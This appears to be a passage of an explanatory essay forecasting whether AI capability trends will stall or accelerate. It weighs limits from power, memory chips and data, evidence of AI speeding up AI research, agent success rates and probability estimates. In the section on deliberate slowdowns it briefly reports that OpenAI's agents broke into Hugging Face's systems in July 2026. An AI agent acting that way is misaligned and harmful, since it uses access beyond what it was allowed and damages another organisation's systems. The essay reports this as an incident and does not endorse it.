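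Electricity is a similar constraint. If the largest training site uses 1 gigawatt and its demand doubles every year, it will need a tenth of all US electricity in under six years. Long before then, the company would have to wait for power stations and transmission lines to be built. In a 2025 piece for Epoch AI, cited by Whitfill and colleagues, Edelman and Ho argued that compute growth will slow because larger projects have longer lead times. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, so limited power is more likely to slow growth gradually than to stop it suddenly, as leakage did with clock speeds.

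A shortage of memory chips looks more like the solar industry's silicon shortage. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 as demand exceeded supply. High prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, but these take years to build, so the shortage would probably cause a pause in the trend.

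Data could run short as well. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that AI companies would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Companies have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for each success. This works well in programming and mathematics, where software can check the result, and poorly where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm. Disk engineers also got around an estimated limit by changing the design, but in AI the new method may have replaced a shortage of text with a shortage of tasks that a computer can check.

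Companies can also slow down deliberately. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026, Axios reported. It paused work on its most capable models again in September after further incidents, according to the Associated Press. By late November it had still released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported and President Trump opposed.

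Pauses of a few weeks are far too short to count as breaks. A binding agreement between governments could cause a break. The closest historical case would be nuclear power, although regulation only partly caused that break.

Several of these causes would probably happen together. A fall in the stock market would reduce spending on chips, power and staff at once, much as slower electricity demand and rising costs hit nuclear power in the same years. Adding up the separate chances of each cause would therefore overstate the chance of a stall.

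### The case for acceleration and the case for slowing

People who expect acceleration point out that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with access to unreleased models. The Indian Express quotes their finding that the company's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that training compute had not started growing faster. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that they attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The researchers also saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

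If this is right, it contradicts the assumption that only computing power limits research. It also undermines the historical base rates, because none of the past technologies in the collection could do research on itself. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Solar power forecasters were also too cautious for years.

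Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Feedback does not guarantee acceleration. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and transistor counts still grew at a steady rate.

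One argument that AI progress will slow is that spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. Another is that tests exaggerate progress on real work. Using Google's and OpenAI's own data, Naam calculates that models are 80% reliable only on research tasks that would take a person up to about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI are more than 30 times as long, and he says the gap is growing.

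OpenAI's figures support both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' unaided success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Putting METR's type of curve through each pair of figures gives these rough horizons:

| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times as long |
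| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times as long |

The horizon doubled about every five months at 50% reliability, close to METR's trend, but barely moved at 80%. Agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing at some short ones, so progress would look rapid to someone who can check and retry the work but slow to someone who needs it to be dependable. The 80% figures lie outside the range of the data and could easily be wrong, though the one for October matches Naam's adjusted estimate.

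Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of tasks in writing code for running finished models. If research needs all these kinds of work, the slowest kind could hold back the rest.

### The probabilities side by side

The table gives the chance of a break in the time-horizon trend, or the nearest figure that each method provides.

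| Method | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone, for a seven-year-old trend | 22% | 42% |
| Base rate of 4% a year | 8% | 18% |
| Age and base rate combined, counting years | 6% | 14% |
| Age and base rate combined, counting doublings | 25% | 46% |
| Errors of past extrapolations | 11% | 8% |
| S-curve fitted to the horizons | Turning point already past | Turning point already past |
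| Compute model, with OpenAI's projection | Little change before 2028 | Break from about 2028 |

Alexander's 22% is higher than the base rate because it ignores the record of older trends, which the gamma formula brings back in.

The chance of a break rises again when we count doublings. The earlier example, a trend that doubled every six months, had a 19% chance of breaking within two years. A trend that doubles every four months will double six times in the next two years instead of four, which raises the chance to 25%. Counting doublings suits training compute because it uses up money and electricity as it grows.

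The extrapolation figures come from applying Farmer and Lafond's method to Lee's five horizons, which grew about 6.4-fold a year. Five horizons give only four changes, so the calculation needs a distribution that allows for very large errors. The five-year chance of a stall is still low because the method assumes a constant average growth rate. A figure of 8% is probably too low for a trend with a visible limit on spending.

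Experts seldom publish a probability that the trend will break. They usually forecast a level or a date, but a forecast of a level can sometimes be converted into a probability. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster recalls giving a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. The best model at the time had reached about five hours, and growth at half the long-run rate would have raised that to nine. If the forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the two figures imply about a 4% chance of nine hours or less. That matches the base rate for one year, although it covers any slow year, not just the start of a lasting break. Opus 4.6 passed nine hours within weeks, if its central estimate is right.

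Other experts expect AI progress to accelerate. Mother Jones reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued against the term "outside view", now thinks an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, will come in 2027. Naam thinks progress on real work is already much slower than the charts suggest. They disagree partly because they look at different measures, so both could be right about the trend they have in mind.

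The base rate and the compute model differ most in their estimates, because the compute model includes a specific, dated cause. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that compute slows as OpenAI projected, and a 70% chance that horizons would then slow in proportion. Together, these give a 35% chance of a break within five years. Applying the 18% base rate to the other 65% of cases raises the total to 47%. That counts some slowdowns from lack of money twice, so the answer should lie between 35% and 47%. A forecaster who believes that AI researchers can largely make up for missing computing power might use 30% instead of 70%, which would give a range of 15% to 30%.
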